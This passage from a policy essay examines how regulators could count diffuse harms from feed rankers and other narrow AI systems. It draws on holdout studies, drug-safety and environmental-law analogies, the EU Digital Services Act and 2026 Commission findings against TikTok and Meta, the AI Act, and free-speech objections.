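When Twitter introduced its algorithmic feed in 2016, it kept a random sample of users on the chronological feed. Huszár and colleagues (2022) used this group, which had nearly 2 million daily active accounts, to study how ranking affected the reach of politicians' tweets. In six of the seven countries they examined, ranking amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left. Facebook has for years shown no advertisements to a random 0.5% of users. Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2024) surveyed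 about 53,000 people, including users who saw advertisements and users who didn't, and found no significant difference in how much money they would want in exchange for giving up Facebook. Researchers could survey similar groups about sleep, mood or their neighbours.

Holdout groups have several limitations. Most use last year's ranker, so the comparison misses any harm that both versions cause. Like other trials on individuals, it also misses effects on society as a whole. If the people a new version hurts most quit the app, the remaining users will look healthy unless researchers track those who left. The company also owns the results, and Meta's findings from Project Mercury became public only through court filings. A rule requiring holdout groups would therefore have to require companies to publish the results, or at least give independent researchers access to them.

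### What drug safety and environmental law offer

Drug regulators face the same difficulty with rare and delayed side effects. Before approval, a company may test a drug on a few thousand people. If none of 3,000 patients has a particular reaction, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 1,000, because at that rate there is a 5% chance of seeing no cases. So after approval, regulators collect reports from doctors and patients, and they can order further studies, restrict the drug or withdraw it.

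Reports work well when a drug causes an unusual injury, but badly when it makes a common illness somewhat more common. Thalidomide, a sedative sold from the late 1950s, caused limb defects so distinctive that individual doctors connected them with the drug. The painkiller Vioxx went on sale in 1999, and a doctor whose 65-year-old patient had a heart attack had little reason to blame it. The decisive evidence came in 2004 from a randomised trial of 2,586 people, designed to test whether the drug prevented bowel polyps. Heart attacks, strokes and similar events occurred in 46 people taking Vioxx and 26 taking a placebo, and the manufacturer withdrew the drug.

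Depression among teenagers is common and has many causes, so any extra cases caused by a feed would be hard to attribute to it, as with Vioxx and heart attacks. A complaints line would miss most of the harm, and a regulator would need randomised comparisons to detect it. Under the drug model, a regulator could allow a ranker's release on condition that someone monitors its users afterwards. This model fits rankers imperfectly because a platform may change its ranker several times a month, while a pill's ingredients stay the same.

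Environmental law has had to deal with damage that many small decisions cause together. From 1978, American federal regulations required agencies to consider a project's cumulative impact, which meant its impact combined with those of other past, present and foreseeable projects. Under the regulations, such impacts can come from "individually minor but collectively significant actions taking place over a period of time." The federal government rescinded these regulations in 2025, but some states have their own rules. Under a 2020 law, New Jersey must normally refuse a permit for certain new polluting facilities if they would add to a disproportionate burden on a poor or minority community.

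Applying this principle to feeds would stop a company from defending each change as too small to matter. The assessor would compare the new ranker with the one from several years ago and count the effects of rival apps on the same users. American water law goes further by setting the total amount of a pollutant that a river can take and dividing it among the sources. Nobody could set such a limit for political hostility at present, but it would be easier to set one for lost hours of sleep.

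### A feed ranker, a chess program and a spam filter

The table applies the tests to three narrow systems, all of which would probably pass a test based on coupling.

| Test | Feed ranker | Chess program | Spam filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between target and values | Potentially wide: engagement can rise while users or others lose | Almost none: users want strong moves | Small: users want less junk and no lost letters |
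| Exposure | Billions of people, often for hours a day | Millions of people, mostly by choice | Billions of people, with almost no attention |
| Reversal when switched off | Partial at best for opinions, and unknown for most other effects | Complete, apart from what players have learned | Quick, apart from messages people missed |
| Measurement by outsiders | Poor without the company's data | Easy: anyone can run it | Fair: anyone can send test messages |

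The chess program passes easily, but that result applies only to the product assessed. An app that used the same program with streaks and notifications to keep children playing past midnight would have a different target and need a new assessment.

Iqbal and colleagues (2022) tested spam filters by signing 102 test accounts up to the mailing lists of American candidates during the 2020 election. Gmail marked 59% more emails from right-wing candidates as spam than from left-wing ones, while Outlook and Yahoo marked more left-wing emails as spam. The filters hadn't malfunctioned, and no voter would have noticed a few missing emails, but such a bias across a whole electorate could be a shared harm. Users could correct it fairly easily by moving messages back to the inbox, and outside researchers found it without Google's help, so a light rule, such as a periodic audit with test accounts, would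 probably be enough.

Of the three, only the feed ranker has both a wide possible gap and a very large exposure. That combination justifies requiring the company to collect evidence, but it can't replace that evidence. A regulator could screen systems on gap and exposure, which are easy to estimate, then use the other two tests to decide how long a study to require and who should run it.

### The Digital Services Act

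The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) already covers much of this harm. It places special duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about 10% of its population. Article 34(1) requires these platforms to identify, analyse and assess systemic risks arising from the design, functioning and use of their services, as the European Board for Digital Services' *Report on systemic risks and mitigations* sets out. A risk can therefore count even if no component of the service fails.

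The article lists four groups of risk: illegal content; effects on fundamental rights; effects on civic discourse, elections and public security; and effects on gender-based violence, public health, minors and people's physical and mental well-being. Political hostility could come under the third and lost sleep under the fourth. Article 34(2) requires platforms to consider how their recommender systems influence these risks. CMPF, a media research centre at the European University Institute, notes that the law's preamble also mentions harm from legal content and from designs that serve advertising.

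Platforms must repeat the assessment every year and before they introduce any function likely to have a critical impact on the risks, according to PPC Land's *Systemic risk*. Article 35 requires them to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks they find. Its list of possible measures includes "testing and adapting their algorithmic systems, including their recommender systems" (Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*). DSA Observatory's *Reclaiming the Algorithm* (2026) contrasts this continuous duty with the temporary "break-glass" changes that Meta chose to make around the 2020 election. Other articles require independent audits, a feed option that doesn't use profiling, and data access for approved researchers.

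In 2026 the European Commission, which enforces these duties for the largest platforms, applied them directly to ranking.

| Date | Company | Preliminary finding | Changes the Commission wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 February | TikTok | Did not adequately assess or reduce the risks of addictive design, including its personalised recommender system | Phase out infinite scroll, add effective screen-time breaks, adapt the recommender system |
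| 10 July | Meta | The same for Instagram and Facebook | Turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, add effective breaks, make the recommender system "less engagement-oriented" |
| 6 November | TikTok | Did not adequately assess or reduce the risk of "rabbit holes" in its "For You" feed | Change the feed |

The European Commission based its February case against TikTok partly on its finding that the company's assessment disregarded how long minors used the app at night and how often users opened it (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). The Commission also found TikTok's screen-time tools too easy to dismiss. Five months later, it made similar points about Meta (*Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach*, 2026).

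The November finding comes closest to addressing diffuse harm. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* objects to endless and repeated exposure to videos about subjects such as sadness, isolation or body image, a pattern that checking videos one at a time would mostly miss. American courts, by contrast, have mostly not intervened in how platforms rank content.

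None of the three findings is final. TikTok said it would contest the February one (Stokel-Walker, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, 2026) and called the November one "fundamentally inaccurate" (Euronews, *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'*, 2026). The companies can examine the evidence and reply before the Commission decides. If the Commission confirms a breach, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. Lawyers could also dispute the Commission's reading of the Act, and Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) calls the legal basis of the Meta finding contestable.

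The findings are better evidence of poor risk assessment than of injury. The DSA makes the company responsible for studying its own risks, so the Commission can act without first proving how many teenagers a feed has harmed. That is a sensible place to put the burden when harm is hard to attribute. The drawback is that the companies also draft the initial list of losses. *Making Systemic Risk Assessments Work* observes that the Act defines the kinds and sources of risk only vaguely, which leaves much to the platforms. The regulators' first survey of systemic risks came in November 2025, less than three months before the first finding against TikTok. In it, they relied on data from the platforms and judged the platforms' management of the risks to be generally effective, according to Agence Europe's *Commission identifies “massive risks” on online platforms*.

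On 11 November 2026 the Commission also proposed a Digital Fairness Act, which would extend consumer law to addictive design. Fernandes and Palumbo note that this act and the KIDS Act, proposed shortly before it, are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions (*From Buzzword to Legal Category*, 2026). Neither is law yet. The Digital Fairness Act would apply 12 months after entering into force, with fines of up to 6% of turnover in some cases (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026).

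In its impact assessment, the Commission estimates that the measures could prevent €13.7 billion of consumer losses a year, including the value of lost time (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026, *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*). That is a regulator's attempt to add up harm across the population, and it comes to about €30 for each person in the EU, though it covers many practices besides addictive feeds. The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* (2026) reports that users would get the option to disable endless scrolling. An option that users have to find and switch on may achieve little, as the Commission found with TikTok's screen-time tools.

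### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, also mentions accumulated harm, but it does much less about feeds. Article 5 bans AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, and systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or their social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the system materially distorts someone's behaviour and causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to. Recital 29, in the Act's preamble, says that significant harm includes "harms that may be accumulated over time", and that the provider need not have intended the harm.

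A recital guides how courts read a law but creates no duty itself. A feed that drove a few vulnerable teenagers to self-harm might also meet the requirement of significant harm, while one that shortened everybody's sleep by ten minutes probably would not, however large the total loss. The same recital protects common and legitimate commercial practices that comply with the law, and a platform would argue that ranking posts is one.

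The AI Act sets its heaviest duties short of a ban for "high-risk" systems, which it lists by use, including hiring and credit scoring. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to add the recommender systems of very large social media platforms to that list. Their makers would have had to manage risks throughout the product's life, keep technical records and provide for human oversight. Negotiators dropped the addition from the final text. The Act now leaves platforms largely to the Digital Services Act (DSA). Under recital 118, AI built into a very large platform is presumed to meet the corresponding AI Act obligations unless significant systemic risks appear that the DSA doesn't cover.

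Leaving feeds to the DSA avoids duplicate paperwork for the same ranker. It also means that an AI law can leave a system off its high-risk list without implying that the system is harmless, because another law covers it. A country that copied the AI Act's list but had no law like the DSA would exempt feeds without that safeguard.

### Television, time and the purpose of a permit

Under Premise 5 of the earlier argument, a criterion for permitting narrow AI should count this kind of harm. One objection is that the added tests would catch far too much. When the Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, ITIF (2026), an American think tank, replied that defining addictive features by "compulsive" or "excessive" use raises the question whether books and television are addictive too. It also pointed out that social media addiction is not a recognised disorder.

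Television can also have diffuse effects. DellaVigna and Kaplan (2007) found that when cable companies introduced Fox News to American towns, the Republican vote share there rose by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points. A newspaper that chooses its headlines by clicks also has a target that differs from its readers' values.

A defender of the tests can reply that they measure more than heavy use. Someone who stays up with a novel is usually glad to have read it, so the gap is small. Anyone can see what a television channel broadcasts, but each user's feed is different and private, and outsiders can't inspect it without the company's help. An hour of lost sleep also counts as a loss whether or not anyone calls its cause an addiction. These differences are real, but they are differences of degree, so a consistent regulator would have to accept that some television would fail the tests. Many countries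 license broadcasters, so that conclusion is less absurd than the objection implies.

Others argue that slow harm is less urgent because society has years to notice a bad feed and respond, but would have no second chance after a pandemic or an escaped superintelligence. Correction is happening without a permit system, through lawsuits, the DSA and companies' own changes, such as X's adjustments to its ranking weights.

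Having time helps only if someone is measuring the damage and it can be undone. American refiners began selling leaded petrol in 1923, doctors warned against it within a few years, and the last country stopped selling it for cars in 2021. The Commission opened its case on Meta's addictive design in May 2024, took 26 months to reach a preliminary finding, and has not reached a final one. A child who was 11 when the case opened is now 13 or 14. Dittmer, a researcher at Amnesty International, blames a process that depends on the platforms' own reports and leaves regulators to prove non-compliance without clear standards. Still, the objection is right that when harm is slow, a regulator can usually allow a system and study it, and has little reason to hold up every release as it might for a system that could help to start a pandemic.

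A more serious objection is that permit proposals such as Aguirre's aim mainly to stop people losing control of AI. An agency with that job needs a few clear rules, such as a cap on computing power, enforced everywhere. If it also had to judge effects on teenagers' sleep, political hostility and petrol prices, it would attract lobbying from every side and might do its main job worse. Competition authorities and child-safety regulators also understand cartels and children better than an AI agency would.

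The best reply accepts the division of labour but insists that someone be responsible for each part. A permit that means only "people can keep control of this system" need not count diffuse harm. But politicians and companies will be tempted to treat permitted systems as safe, and if governments restrict general AI, investment may move into narrow systems and make the neglected problems larger. The agency could address this concern with little effort by stating what it hasn't examined and by alerting another regulator to any system with a wide gap and a large exposure. This weakens premise 5 considerably, because the harm then has to count somewhere in the law but not necessarily in the safety criterion. If no other regulator has the power to act, premise 5 regains its original strength.

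### Ranking as speech

The remaining objection is that a government which regulates ranking decides what people get to read. Hostility isn't always bad, since campaigns against corruption or police violence are angry too, and a government could have them demoted by calling them a risk to civic discourse. Myanmar's generals would have welcomed that power. Platforms can also argue that choosing which posts to show is their own speech. The US Supreme Court has left that question open for feeds that respond only to users' behaviour.

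The danger to free expression depends on what the rule requires. An order to demote angry posts about politics restricts speech by its content, while a requirement to run a holdout group, publish the results or offer a chronological feed applies whatever the posts say. In September 2025 a federal appeals court let most of a California law on personalised feeds for minors stand against a general challenge, but blocked a part that would have hidden "like" counts from them by default. The DSA tries to limit that danger by requiring platforms to consider freedom of expression when they choose a remedy.

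Neutral rules reduce the problem but don't remove it. Someone has to decide which outcomes platforms must measure, and a ministry that chose "distrust of the government" would be steering debate while appearing only to collect data. American courts have also been wary of compulsory reports. In 2024 the same appeals court ruled against a California law that made platforms disclose how they handled categories such as hate speech and extremism. The objection is therefore strongest for political hostility, where the harm is hardest to separate from the speech, and weaker for sleep, which a platform could protect by ending the feed at midnight, whatever it contains.
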